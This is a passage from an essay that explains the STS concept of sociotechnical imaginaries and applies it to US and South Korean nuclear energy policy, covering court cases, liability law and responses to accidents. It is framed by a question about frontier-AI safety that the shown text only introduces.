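# Sociotechnical imaginaries in nuclear energy policy, and whether one vision of frontier-AI safety crowds out other views of AI risk

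## What a sociotechnical imaginary is

A sociotechnical imaginary is a shared vision of a good society that people expect to reach through science and technology, and that institutions support with money, rules and public ceremony. The term comes from science and technology studies (STS), which studies how science, technology and society shape one another. Sheila Jasanoff of the Harvard Kennedy School and Sang-Hyun Kim of Hanyang University in South Korea introduced it to explain why the American and South Korean governments treated nuclear power so differently, even though South Korea had bought American reactors and the two countries ran much the same machines. *Containing the Atom* (Jasanoff and Kim, 2009) argues that the American state presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that might run out of control and needed "containment", while South Korea's leaders pursued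 "atoms for development". The two countries later responded very differently to the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. Reactor physics cannot explain the difference, so Jasanoff and Kim looked for an explanation in what each nation imagined it was building.

A similar question arises in AI safety. Companies, governments and funders are making decisions about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) based on futures that nobody has observed. Some critics hold that one of those futures, a catastrophe to be prevented, has pushed other concerns aside. Judging that claim requires an account of how a picture of the future comes to influence institutions, which the concept of a sociotechnical imaginary is meant to provide.

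### From a grant proposal to a definition

Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling set out an early version of the idea in *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*, a proposal for a two-year research project due to begin in July 2007. They defined imaginaries as "imagined forms of social life and social order" that centre on carrying out innovative scientific or technological projects. They planned to compare the United States, South Korea and Germany on nuclear power, stem cells and nanotechnology.

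Jasanoff and colleagues opened with an example from stem cell research. Hwang Woo-Suk, a celebrated South Korean scientist, was exposed for fabricating results, yet one poll found that nearly 70 per cent of South Koreans would still give his team a second chance if it had the "indigenous technology" to produce cloned human embryos. Jasanoff and colleagues thought people had interpreted the fraud in the light of a hoped-for national future in which Korean technology holds off foreign competitors, while foreign observers dismissed the reaction as nationalism. On their account, such visions both describe futures that can be reached and prescribe the ones that ought to be. They also claimed that imaginaries can shape technological design, channel public spending and justify who shares in the benefits of progress.

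The 2009 article kept most of the wording but focused it more on nations. It defined imaginaries as "collectively imagined forms of social life and social order", visible in how a country designs and completes "nation-specific scientific and/or technological projects". In 2015, Jasanoff and Kim published *Dreamscapes of Modernity*, a collection of case studies. Its opening chapter, by Jasanoff, gave the definition that most researchers now use. It describes sociotechnical imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". These visions draw on shared understandings of social life and of a social order that people consider "attainable through, and supportive of, advances in science and technology". Under this definition, corporations, social movements and professional societies can have imaginaries as well as nations.

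The new version spread quickly. In *Shaping the future*, Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne (2025) found 1,823 publications up to December 2021 that cited the 2009 article or the 2015 book. They identified 306 articles from 150 journals that made real use of the concept. Energy was the most common subject, and nuclear power the most common kind of energy.

Scholars disagree a little about where the concept came from. Rudek (2021), in *Capturing the invisible*, traces it to Benedict Anderson's account of nations as imagined communities, Charles Taylor's "social imaginaries", and the anthropologist George Marcus's research on how scientists picture the future of their own work. Jasanoff and Simmet (2021), in *Renewing the Future*, insist that it arose independently within STS, from the idea of co-production.

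Co-production is the claim that knowledge and technology take shape together with the social order around them. *The governance of sociotechnical transformations to sustainability* (Beck, Jasanoff and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from climate policy. Governments agreed on temperature targets. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, then selected pathways consistent with those targets, which narrowed the field to a small set of technical routes to one endpoint. The political goal shaped the science, which in turn shaped which policies looked possible. A sociotechnical imaginary is the forward-looking part of this process, the picture of a future society that comes with a technical project, usually without anyone having voted on it.

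### Five conditions and the evidence for them

Jasanoff's definition packs several conditions into one sentence, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

Showing that a group holds a vision *collectively* takes more than showing that many people have heard of it. The Program on Science, Technology and Society at Harvard, in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries*, sets the threshold at the point where a vision takes hold in other minds and people start working to make it real. Evidence of this would include people outside the founding circle who treat the vision as a premise of their own work, and organisations that adopted it without being paid to. Evidence can also show that a "national" imaginary is much less national than the official papers suggest. Smith and Tidwell, whose research Rudek summarises, studied miners and other residents of mining areas and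 found that these energy producers imagined the future of energy differently from the dominant vision, which was built around consumers.

*Institutional stabilisation* is easier to document. Beck and colleagues name the allocation of resources, the development of research priorities and particular procedures as signs of it. A budget line, a standing agency or a licensing rule would each be evidence, and stronger evidence if it outlasted the people who set it up.

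*Public performance* means acting out a future in front of an audience, and does not imply pretence. The Harvard programme's stock example is John F. Kennedy's speech committing the United States to a moon landing, in which he presented both a technical goal and an idea of America. A smaller example comes from Rwanda, where the government imagined using information technology to rebuild the country after the genocide. Schoolchildren there marked the opening of a computer centre with a song and a comic sketch about how computers would transform their lives. Matthew Paskins (2017), reviewing *Dreamscapes of Modernity* for the British Society for Literature and Science, singles out the episode and complains that the book leaves out what the children sang. Officials can also perform a future by showing visitors working equipment as proof that the promised world has begun to arrive. Researchers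 should look for repeated performances, because one speech is weak evidence.

To show that a future is *desirable* to its promoters, a researcher asks what they think it is good for and who they think would benefit. The answers vary more than the technologies do. For example, in a preliminary sketch of three countries, Jasanoff and colleagues expected Americans to see the benefit of innovation as staying ahead, South Koreans as catching up, and Germans as regaining a lost position.

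In a sociotechnical imaginary, advances in *science and technology* must be the means of reaching the imagined society, and that society must in turn favour further advances. A simple check is whether the vision still makes sense without the technology. The Rwandan plan would not make sense without it, whereas a hope for lower taxes would.

### Neighbouring concepts

Several older terms cover nearby ground, and a loose writer could swap any of them for "imaginary" without a reader noticing.

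*Ideology* is the hardest concept to separate from an imaginary. Jasanoff says the two are different, according to Futures Garden's *Sociotechnical Imaginaries from Jasanoff*, a thesis chapter on her work. Her definition of an imaginary suggests that the difference lies in technology, since an ideology is a general set of beliefs about how power and goods should be distributed and need not involve any particular technology. A socialist and a free-marketeer may share a vision of a country running on abundant nuclear electricity but disagree about who should own the plants.

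A *media frame* is a way of presenting an issue in news and commentary. The Harvard programme's *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project* contrasts media packages, which are defined mainly by talk, with imaginaries, which often go along with the active use of state power and the management of dissent. The sociologists Gamson and Modigliani observed that the mushroom cloud seldom appeared in media coverage of nuclear power during a ten-year period that included Three Mile Island. Jasanoff and Kim called this observation misleading, because people can connect reactors with bombs without any newspaper printing the picture. Their supporting evidence, some 40,800 results from an online image search about thirty years later, is thin. The principle is sound enough, but a vision that can operate without appearing in the coverage is also harder to disprove.

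A *policy agenda* is a list of problems that a government intends to act on. Imaginaries are less explicit, less tied to single issues and less directed at particular goals. They are also less accountable, because parliament can question a minister about a missed target much more easily than about an unstated idea of progress.

Sociologists of innovation use *expectations* to mean claims about what a specific technology will soon be able to do, which people make to attract attention, money and partners. Hendriks and colleagues illustrate how expectations differ from imaginaries with research on "Industry 4.0", the German programme for digitally connected factories. Individual companies' promises of more efficient processes and new business models were expectations. The imaginary was the broader picture of Germany's industrial future and of social progress, which already existed and made the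 promises easier to believe.

A *vanguard vision* is a future promoted by a small group that has not yet been widely adopted or built into institutions. The sociologist Stephen Hilgartner introduced the term in a study of synthetic biology, the engineering of living organisms. A vanguard vision may grow into an imaginary, but it is not guaranteed to. Hendriks and colleagues cite a study of technologies for removing carbon dioxide from the air in Sweden, where technical experts and some policymakers strongly backed the vision but it did not catch on in wider society. Of all these distinctions, this one matters most for a new technology, because members of a confident and well-funded vanguard can mistake their own agreement for society's.

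### Three test cases

One person's manifesto about a technological future is not yet an imaginary, however many people read it. According to the Harvard programme's guidance, individuals do not have imaginaries in the intended sense, although people who lead institutions or movements may be especially good at creating them. *Dreamscapes of Modernity* gives the example of Cecil Rhodes, the mining magnate and colonial politician, who had a personal vision for southern Africa based on mines, farms and buildings that kept the races apart. According to Paskins's report of the chapter, that vision grew into a collective one and provided the infrastructure of the racist state in the twentieth century.

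It is harder to say whether a company's mission counts as an imaginary. The definition has included corporations since 2015, the Harvard programme lists IBM and Apple among the organisations with their own imaginaries, and *Dreamscapes of Modernity* has a chapter on the agricultural company Syngenta and its genetically modified rice. But a mission statement shows only that managers perform a vision in public. It does not show whether staff share that vision, or whether it governs spending and hiring when it becomes expensive. The definition also does not settle the question of scale. A vision may be a full imaginary within a firm but still a vanguard vision in the country as a whole, so a claim that a corporate vision is an imaginary should specify who holds it.

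The word "desirable" does not obviously cover a feared future that people organise to avoid. Jasanoff chose the word deliberately. According to Futures Garden's summary of the 2015 chapter, she gives desirable futures priority because efforts to build new technological worlds rest on "positive visions of social progress", and the fears that accompany those visions are secondary. Later in the same book, a passage quoted by Rudek expands the definition to visions of desirable futures "(or of resistance against the undesirable)". Jasanoff's later work with Beck and colleagues also refers to "desirable (or resisted)" futures.

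Austria is the standard case. It kept out nuclear power and genetically modified food, and over time many Austrians came to imagine their country as free of them. A research summary on the Harvard programme's site calls this a "reverse" imaginary. The case fits the parenthesis in Jasanoff's definition well but the main clause badly, since a society that refuses a technology is not obviously attained through advances in technology. It still seems to qualify because the refusal came with a positive picture of the nation that Austrians could be proud of. Shared dread would not meet the definition on its own, but it plausibly would if it were attached to an image of the society worth protecting and to some view of what science should do for that society.

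### How researchers study imaginaries

Researchers cannot observe an imaginary directly, so they infer it from indirect evidence. The Harvard programme's *Methodological Pointers* recommend combining several kinds of evidence, because each kind misses something.

Researchers start with official documents (legislative hearings, policy reports, court opinions and speeches), mostly because they are easy to get. They read these for recurring themes, such as appeals to American exceptionalism, and for how officials describe risk, responsibility and the public good. These texts favour the imaginations of elites, a limitation noted in the guidance. Pamphlets and reports from campaigners partly offset this bias. Images, films and advertising help researchers study companies and popular movements, many of which leave no official record. Open-ended interviews and workplace observation can reveal assumptions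 that nobody has written down.

Controversies are especially useful because when a community fights a waste site or a company goes to court, people who rarely publish anything have to say what future they want, and their opponents have to answer. According to Futures Garden, Jasanoff recommends studying the law because judges must choose between rival ideas of the good, and their rulings often reproduce the dominant one. Fiction is also useful evidence. People still borrow from *Frankenstein* to describe technology out of control, as campaigners against genetically modified crops did with the word "Frankenfoods".

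Jasanoff regards comparison as the most promising method for studying imaginaries. People rarely notice the assumptions that everyone around them shares, and comparing countries makes them visible. In a study that Hendriks and colleagues describe, Pfotenhauer and Jasanoff followed the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's model of innovation to three countries. In Britain, it became a contained project at Cambridge University meant to revive British leadership. Portugal turned it into a nationwide network for catching up, and Singapore made it part of a global alliance meant to help the city-state overcome the limits of its small size. If the researchers had studied only Singapore, its version might have looked like the obvious way to interpret the model.

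### What an imaginary can and cannot explain

Interpretive researchers in this tradition compare places to understand how people in each came to see an outcome as sensible. In much of political science, by contrast, a researcher may compare two countries that are alike in most respects to isolate the factor that explains a difference in outcome. Interpretive researchers also question categories that the political scientist takes for granted, such as "the nation". The Harvard programme states that interpretive comparison "does not necessarily attempt to establish causal connections" that would hold across cases.

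Jasanoff and Simmet criticize energy researchers for treating imaginaries as independent variables, ready-made causes of a transition's success or failure. They argue that imaginaries, if they are variables at all, are dependent ones. In their view, researchers need to explain how a vision formed and became established, which memories and practices it drew on, and which alternatives were abandoned. Beck and colleagues say much the same about Germany's turn from nuclear power to renewable energy. They cite accidents abroad, a national culture of risk regulation and an energetic environmental movement, and deny that any single cause explains the change.

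Interpretive evidence can show that an imaginary made a budget seem reasonable, or that ministers used it to justify a law, but it cannot by itself show that the imaginary caused either. For a causal claim, the vision should predate the decision, and records should show that decision-makers reasoned from it rather than citing it afterwards. Researchers also have to weigh rival explanations, such as fuel prices, military needs or industry lobbying. A comparable case where the vision was weak and the funding did not follow would greatly strengthen the claim.

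Arguments about imaginaries can also be circular. Researchers usually cite funding and legislation as evidence that a vision has become institutionally stable. If they use a budget to establish that an imaginary exists, they cannot then use the imaginary to explain the same budget. The two steps need separate evidence, or at least evidence from different dates.

The founders have not always kept to their own restraint. In the 2007 proposal, they wrote that imaginaries have the power to "channel public expenditures", and in the 2009 article, that they have "underwritten" different national responses to nuclear accidents. Both phrases would ordinarily be read as causal. In 2013 Jasanoff and Kim wrote more carefully that imaginaries are "never strictly determinative of policy outcomes" but are cultural resources that help shape how societies respond to innovation. The policy theorist Carol Bacchi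 (2022), who quotes the passage, still worries that it turns imaginaries into "things" that make things happen. Her worry is fair, because to "help shape" a response is to cause it in part, and a researcher who claims this still needs to show how it happened and how much it mattered.

### Criticisms and replies

In *The voyages of concepts*, the sociologist Mark Carrigan (2021) objects that the conditions in the definition must vary independently. A vision can have firm institutional support but few believers, or many believers but no budget. If two imaginaries differ that much, it is unclear whether a researcher who compares them is comparing things of the same kind. Carrigan also finds it unclear when a vision becomes an imaginary. Jasanoff holds that one person's vision does so only when others have "communally adopted" it, but nobody has said how communal adoption differs from many individuals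 coming to agree. Researchers who call a vision an imaginary may seem to explain why an idea has spread when they have only said that it has.

The concept's defenders have two partial answers. The Harvard programme compares imaginaries with democracy, which meant different things in Periclean Athens and in the United States of 1787 but remains a useful concept because its meaning stretches only within limits. Hilgartner's term "vanguard vision" also gives a name to the lower end of the scale. Neither answer establishes the point at which a vision counts as an imaginary, and there may be no such point. It is therefore more informative to report how far a vision meets each condition than to give a yes or no, as the Swedish carbon-removal case shows.

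Bacchi also objects that phrases like "the American sociotechnical imagination" make a divided country sound united. The researchers Svea Kiesewetter, Lina Rahm and Johanna Tangnäs replied on the same page that several imaginaries often coexist in one society, and that tension arises in each of the four phases through which Jasanoff traces them: origins, embedding in institutions and habits, resistance, and extension to new places. They suggested reading "collectively imagined" as "often represented as". That is sensible, but showing that powerful people often represent a vision as shared is a weaker finding than showing that people share it.

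The other standing criticism is that researchers use the concept inconsistently. Rudek examined 43 articles on energy and found that 21 relied on the 2015 definition and 17 on the earlier, national one. Together, the articles drew on ten different theories to explain what imaginaries do. Rudek also found that the original work leaves basic questions open, including how an imaginary emerges, why one becomes dominant while another stays marginal, and how to measure its effects.

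Jasanoff and Simmet accept that careless use has diluted the concept and blame the users. When a reviewer asked them to consider its weaknesses, they called the request "a little puzzling", arguing that interpretive concepts either illuminate something or do not and cannot easily be classed as strong or weak. This defence makes the concept untestable, because it credits the concept when it illuminates but does not fault it when it misleads. Hendriks and colleagues are less troubled by the variety of uses and regard much of it as development. Geographers, for instance, have added attention to land and materials that the original framework lacked. Hendriks and colleagues also note that most of the 306 articles they reviewed deal with the 2000s and 2010s and fewer than ten study historical imaginaries, so the literature contains little evidence about how visions hold up over several decades,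 which matters for any claim about lasting influence.

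## How the United States and South Korea imagined nuclear power

*Containing the Atom*, the comparison that introduced the concept of sociotechnical imaginaries, covers the period from the aftermath of Hiroshima to the late 2000s, longer than most later studies of imaginaries. Jasanoff and Kim relied mainly on speeches, statutes, court rulings and agency reports, and set aside mass media and popular culture. Their evidence therefore shows more about how the two states presented nuclear power than about what ordinary people thought of it.

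### The American state as promoter and guardian

In the early 1950s American officials wanted to promote a technology that most people knew as a weapon. President Dwight Eisenhower addressed this problem in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 8 December 1953. According to the Eisenhower Library's *Atoms for Peace* (1953), he began by saying that the United States had set off 42 test explosions and that its stockpile was many times more powerful than all the bombs and shells used in the Second World War combined. He then proposed that the nuclear powers give part of their uranium to an international agency, which would guard it and share it out for farming, medicine and electricity in "the power-starved areas of the world". He said it was not enough to take the weapon away from soldiers, and that it had to go to people who could "strip its military casing and adapt it to the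 arts of peace".

Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, drawing on Jasanoff and Kim, describes Eisenhower's speech as splitting the atom a second time, into a peaceful atom and a military one. Eisenhower promised protection as well as benefits, saying scientists would make the uranium store practically immune to surprise seizure. He also said peaceful atomic power was already "here--now--today", four years before the first full-scale American nuclear power station produced electricity.

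The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened civilian nuclear power to private companies and required the Atomic Energy Commission both to promote it and to protect the public from it. Del Pero (2015), in *'We Are All Harrisburg'*, calls this a significant conflict of interests. Insurers would not provide the cover that utilities and their suppliers needed, so in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited liability for a nuclear accident to $560 million and left taxpayers to provide most of that sum. Congress later raised the limit many times. By the early 2000s, each site had to carry $300 million of insurance, and the total available after an accident was about $10 billion.

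"Containment" describes these arrangements well, but it leaves out much of the official enthusiasm for nuclear power. Del Pero recalls Disney's "our friend, the atom", the promise of power "too cheap to meter", and an Atomic Energy Commission chairman who compared a new type of reactor to a goddess of fertility. Utilities committed to 68 reactors between 1966 and 1968, compared with only 22 in the previous eleven years. The United States, too, had a period of atoms for development. The state had been a guardian in law since 1954, but that role probably became dominant only in the 1970s, when environmental groups began to contest licences. In 1974 Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission and gave its regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

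### Four Supreme Court cases

Jasanoff and Kim use four Supreme Court decisions from 1978 and 1983 to show how American institutions sorted the arguments about nuclear power. In all four, opponents of nuclear plants won in a lower court but lost in the Supreme Court.

The Supreme Court considered the cap on accident liability in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). People living near reactors that Duke Power was building in the Carolinas argued that Congress had unconstitutionally taken away their right to full compensation. A lower court agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed the decision. The justices accepted that private companies might not build reactors without a limit, and they thought a guaranteed fund of $560 million, backed by a promise that Congress would act if the damage went higher, was a fair substitute for suing a utility that might go bankrupt. They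 left Congress to decide whether the country should have plants that companies would not run at their own risk.

*Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (Rehnquist, 1978), decided a few months earlier, concerned who could question the experts. Rehnquist's opinion for a unanimous Court recounted that when the licensing hearing for a plant in Vernon, Vermont, opened in August 1971, the board refused to consider the environmental effects of reprocessing fuel and disposing of the waste. The Atomic Energy Commission then moved the subject out of individual hearings and into a single national rule. At a two-day hearing on the rule in February 1973, groups could make statements but could not cross-examine anyone. The final rule contained a table of numbers for the environmental effects of the fuel cycle, which licensing boards were to include in the cost-benefit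 analysis for each plant.

An appeals court struck down the rule because it thought the hearing had been inadequate. The Supreme Court held that judges may almost never demand more procedure from an agency than Congress has required. By then the Commission accepted that it had to count waste when it licensed a plant, but local opponents had lost the chance to dispute the numbers and question witnesses at the hearing on their nearby plant.

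The same judgment covered two reactors planned for Midland, Michigan. A local group called Saginaw had submitted 119 environmental objections, 17 of them about saving energy instead of building the plant. The licensing board replied that it was "beyond our province" to ask whether people's customary uses of electricity were proper. The Commission later ruled that opponents who raised conservation had to offer specific proposals and some evidence for them. The Court sided with the Commission, which left it largely up to opponents to show that a plant wasn't needed.

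The Supreme Court considered the waste table again in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC* (1983). It had sent the rule back to the lower court for further review in 1978, according to InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental law. The dispute was now about one entry, which required licensing boards to assume that permanently buried waste would release nothing harmful into the environment. No permanent repository existed, but the Court upheld the assumption, saying that judges should be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. A board therefore could not refuse a licence or attach conditions to it because its members doubted that anyone would ever bury the waste safely.

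The last case, *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983), arose from the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. One of the site's two reactors had partly melted down in March 1979, and the company wanted to restart the undamaged one. People Against Nuclear Energy (PANE), a residents' group, argued that the regulator had to consider the psychological harm a restart would do to people who had lived through the accident. The Court did not deny that the harm was real, but it held that the environmental statute covered effects closely connected to a change in the physical environment, and that distress caused by the risk of an accident was too remote. After this ruling, the regulator could exclude fear from its review.

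Together, the four rulings left Congress to decide whether to use nuclear power and experts at the regulator to estimate its dangers. Residents could still comment, bring evidence and sue, but only on other questions. This supports Jasanoff and Kim's account of a state that promised to contain the technology and asked citizens to trust its methods.

The support is uneven, however. *Vermont Yankee* applies to federal agencies in general, and Rehnquist drew on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 and on cases about broadcasting. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Vermont Yankee*, a commentary from 1978, likewise treats the case as a decision about how far judges may supervise agencies. The justices might well have ruled the same way in a case about pesticides. *Duke Power* is much better evidence of a specifically nuclear vision, because Congress had written that liability cap for the nuclear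 industry alone. Opponents also achieved a good deal within the system. According to Del Pero, they used lawsuits and licensing hearings to delay many plants and stop some.

### American responses to accidents and waste

After Three Mile Island, the American government set out to improve its containment of nuclear power. The reactor's containment building had kept most of the radioactive material inside. A presidential commission blamed poor operator training and complacency at the company and the regulator, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission paused licensing while it wrote new requirements for control rooms, training and emergency plans. Del Pero's article opens with an incident report that shows the same thinking on a small scale. An operator looking for a light switch had hit a breaker by mistake and cut off the flow of water, and the company responded by moving the light switch.

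American officials treated Chernobyl mostly as a Soviet failure. They pointed out that the Soviet reactor differed in design from American ones and lacked a comparable containment building. In 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded that the accident called for no immediate changes to its rules on reactor design or operation. Officials could not blame Three Mile Island on foreign engineering, which is one reason it did more damage to the American promise of control.

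Disposing of nuclear waste has been even harder. In 1987 Congress told the Department of Energy to study only one site for a permanent repository, Yucca Mountain in Nevada, which ended the official comparison with other places. Nevada fought the decision for decades, scientists disagreed about how water would move through the rock over many thousands of years, and the repository was never built. According to Jasanoff's 2021 slides for the National Academies, a congressional committee killed the project's funding again in 2019.

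Military waste was handled differently. In March 1999 the Department of Energy opened a repository for it near Carlsbad, New Mexico. Jasanoff and Kim note that the department could plan the site without having to placate civilian populations. Even there, officials had to design "permanent markers" to keep future people from digging into the waste by accident. In doing so, they admitted that containment might depend on warnings that people could still understand thousands of years from now.

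### Atoms for development in South Korea

South Koreans were connecting science with national recovery before they had a state of their own. In January 1947, while the country was under American military occupation, the newspaper *Donga-ilbo* ran a series of columns called "Scientific Design for Reconstructing the Fatherland". Syngman Rhee, president from 1948 to 1960, extended this hope to nuclear power. He spoke at an Atoms for Peace exhibition in Seoul in 1956, and his government founded an atomic energy research institute in 1959. Rhee was also interested in bombs. Yoon Se-Won, one of the physicists who led the early programme, later recalled that Rhee asked him in 1957 whether Korea could build them. Eisenhower's distinction between peaceful and military uses of nuclear energy seems to have mattered less in Seoul than in Washington.

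Park Chung Hee, an army officer who seized power in 1961, made science and technology an explicit means of economic growth. In *Containing the Atom*, Jasanoff and Kim trace the idea from his speeches of 1966 and 1967 to the authoritarian constitution of 1972, in which a new article called for the development of the national economy and "of science and technology for this goal". The democratic constitution of 1987 kept a similar provision. Its survival is good evidence of institutional stability, since the people who rewrote the constitution had strong reason to remove anything that was only Park's.

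South Korea bought its first power reactor, Kori-1, from the American company Westinghouse and began operating it in 1978. But the government did not want to keep buying reactors from foreign companies. By 1984, a state-backed engineering company was studying a standard reactor design for the whole country. For the third and fourth reactors at Yŏnggwang, ordered in 1987, the American supplier Combustion Engineering agreed to transfer its technology, and staff at the research institute took on much of the reactor design. The result was the Korean Standard Nuclear Power Plant. Jasanoff and Kim rely largely on this history to claim that the state "incorporated" the atom as well as importing it.

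In the 1990s an international consortium planned to build reactors of this type in North Korea in exchange for a freeze on the North's own nuclear programme. South Koreans generally welcomed the plan, as did many activists who otherwise opposed nuclear power or sympathised with its opponents. They hoped it would ease tension and relieve hardship in the North. Even people who did not want a reactor at home could evidently see one in the North as a symbol of national reconciliation.

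South Korean law dealt much less with what would happen after an accident. In 1975 it limited liability to 3 billion won, or $6.2 million, about a ninetieth of the American figure. The government raised the limit to 6 billion won in 1987 and to 50 billion in 2001. Poverty could explain the 1975 limit, when the American economy was almost eighty times as large as South Korea's, but not the 2001 limit. By then South Korea had become rich without revising its view of how much protection the public needed. The American economy was only about twenty times as large, but the American total of $10 billion was some 250 times the Korean limit.

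South Korean officials treated Three Mile Island and Chernobyl as questions of technical competence, and concluded that Korea needed well-trained engineers and a firmer command of its own designs. In the first days of April 1979, three national newspapers ran articles on the safety of the country's plants, but the episode was treated as a minor mechanical and electrical malfunction. Government yearbooks and the research institute's annual reports kept describing safety in the same technical terms. South Korea had one power reactor at the time of the Three Mile Island accident and nine by the end of 1989.

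The first strong public challenge drew on the government's own concern with national independence. In 1982 the researchers Peter Hayes and Tim Shorrock accused American companies of "dumping reactors in Asia", and in 1988 the safety of the two new Yŏnggwang reactors became a major issue during the National Assembly's annual audit of the government. The science ministry answered this political complaint about dependence on foreigners with a technical review, inviting foreign experts from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to carry out an independent safety analysis.

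### The two countries side by side

| | United States | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | A release of radiation, which engineering, licensing and insurance must contain | Falling behind other countries; accidents are a problem of skill |
| Benefit | Cheap power and growth through private companies | National development and mastery of a foreign technology |
| Role of the public | Interested parties who may comment, intervene and sue within set limits | Citizens who support a national project; from the 1980s, an audience to persuade |
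| Response to accidents | Inquiries, a pause in licensing, new rules and long court cases | Training, technical review and continued construction |

The table makes each country's vision look more settled than it was, and the part in the third row changed most. An article published by the IAEA describes growing local demonstrations in South Korea and a new Public Acceptance Committee, which the nuclear industry's association set up in March 1986, a month before Chernobyl and more than a year before the military-backed government gave way to mass protests for democracy. In 1992, after unrest over a waste site on Anmyŏn Island, the government also set up a foundation to calm fears about nuclear facilities. Officials had begun to think they had to win public support, but they still offered the public little say in the decision.

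### What the 2013 article adds

Four years later, in *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and National Energy Policies*, Jasanoff and Kim (2013) broadened their study from nuclear power to energy as a whole and added Germany to the comparison. They argued that a change of fuel is also likely to change how people live and work and how benefits and burdens are distributed, so analysts should study these effects alongside costs and engineering.

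In an advance abstract, Jasanoff and Kim argued that American policy on nuclear power, coal and biofuels had "privatized the benefits while nationalizing the risks". Companies take the profits and the state covers the losses, which keeps those losses out of public view. The Price-Anderson Act fits this description closely. The 2009 article had presented the American state chiefly as a regulator, and the abstract adds its role as an insurer.

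The extension also complicates the earlier argument. Few people have ever thought of coal or corn ethanol as a runaway technology. If the American state protects investors in those industries too, the liability cap may reflect a general commitment to free markets more than a particular vision of the atom as a danger to be contained. Both could be at work, but the cap would then be weaker evidence for the containment vision.

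### Rival explanations

Energy scarcity is the simplest alternative explanation. South Korea has almost no oil or gas of its own. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) counted 24 nuclear plants there, supplying about 26 per cent of the country's electricity, and noted that economic growth since the 1970s had closely tracked nuclear development. With so little fuel, the country had good reasons to build reactors whatever its leaders imagined. But scarcity does not determine how much accident victims should receive or who may speak at a hearing. It also cannot explain why the same ideas appear in fields unrelated to fuel. In a study of stem cell research, Kim describes activists who unsuccessfully challenged a dominant national vision that valued science mainly for industrial competitiveness.

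Tidwell and Smith (2015), in *Morals, Materials, and Technoscience*, go further and argue that "energy security" is itself a sociotechnical imaginary, which they trace to a 1952 US government report. They are right that governments choose what to count as security. But South Korea would have had to import its oil in 1973 however its government defined security, so their argument does not rule out scarcity as a cause. Scarcity probably explains much of why the country wanted as many reactors as it did, while the vision explains more about the terms on which it built them.

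Authoritarian rule is a stronger rival explanation for the period before 1987. A government that jailed its critics did not need a shared vision to keep them out of nuclear policy. Protest grew once the country became democratic, which fits this explanation, and some later disputes, notably at Buan, were fierce. But support for nuclear power survived the change of regime, and Jasanoff and Kim cite historians who find that Park's rule also relied on spontaneous consent from ordinary people. World Nuclear News' *Building plants builds support in South Korea* reports a survey of 800 people taken after the country won a contract to build reactors in the United Arab Emirates. In that survey, 88.4 per cent thought it necessary to develop the nuclear industry. The figure deserves some caution because it came from the foundation that the government had created to promote acceptance of nuclear power.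 However, a government poll by two commercial firms found a similar 90 per cent in January 2026, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Ministry Releases Results of Nationwide Public Opinion Survey*.

This support did not always extend to having a plant nearby. Only 31.1 per cent of respondents in the earlier survey said they would not oppose one near their home, and *Perceived Dangers of Nuclear Power*, an academic survey, also found that Koreans could back nuclear policy without welcoming a facility in their own neighbourhood. These answers are consistent with a vision that people accept for the nation's sake, but ordinary self-interest could also explain them.

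South Korea's alliance with the United States and the interests of reactor exporters explain how nuclear technology reached the country. The United States supplied training and reactors, and in the 1970s it pressed Park to give up his work towards a bomb. Shorrock calculated in 1982 that the Export-Import Bank, which finances American exports, had put $2.5 billion into Westinghouse's sales to South Korea. Without that money the country would surely have built fewer reactors, or built them later. But if American influence were the whole explanation, the two countries should have become more alike in their rules as well as their reactors. American influence also doesn't explain why South Korean officials worked so hard to stop depending on American suppliers, although Combustion Engineering was willing to sell them help in doing so.

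In the American case, the main rival explanation is cost. American utilities ordered no new reactors for about thirty years after 1978, and cancellations had begun well before Three Mile Island. Del Pero attributes the industry's troubles to environmental awareness, distrust of experts, tighter regulation, and utilities that oversold the technology and misjudged demand after the oil shock. High interest rates and slow construction added to these troubles. A utility manager who needed no extra electricity had reason enough to cancel a reactor, with or without a vision of containment. But the two explanations partly overlap, because some of the expense came from safety rules and delays that followed from the promise to contain the technology.

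None of these rival explanations accounts for all the differences between the two countries. Between them, they explain why South Korea wanted reactors, why it could ignore opponents, who sold it the equipment, and why American orders stopped. Jasanoff and Kim's account best explains why officials in the two countries drew different lessons from the same accident, and why each country's institutions treated some questions as reasonable and others as out of place. It does not explain how much nuclear power each country built.

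### What two cases cannot establish

In the 1970s the United States and South Korea differed in wealth, size, resources, military position, form of government and legal system, and South Korea had no equivalent of the American licensing hearing. With only two countries and so many differences, nobody can work out how much each difference contributed. A better test of the vision's influence would need a poor, energy-hungry dictatorship that did not connect nuclear power with development, or a rich democracy that did. France comes close to the second description, and the historian Gabrielle Hecht has shown how closely its engineers tied reactors to national greatness, but the 2009 comparison does not include it.

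The researchers may also have found what they were looking for. In their 2007 proposal, Jasanoff and colleagues had already listed "falling behind" as the risk that South Korea would fear most, and the 2009 article says much the same. The American half is more reassuring, because there they seem to have changed their minds as they worked. In the proposal, they expected Americans to worry about over-regulation and terrorism, but the article describes a state that won trust by promising to regulate.

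*The contested politics of the Asian atom* (Park and Sovacool, 2018) compares South Korea with Japan instead of the United States. South Korea no longer looks exceptional in this comparison, because both countries kept their commitment to nuclear power after the Fukushima accident of 2011. Park and Sovacool also examine where nuclear facilities were built, and expect them to end up in remote and economically marginal communities. Their comparison shows differences within each country between the communities that use the electricity and those that live beside the reactors, which a study of national visions can easily miss.

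## How a shared vision can become a monoculture

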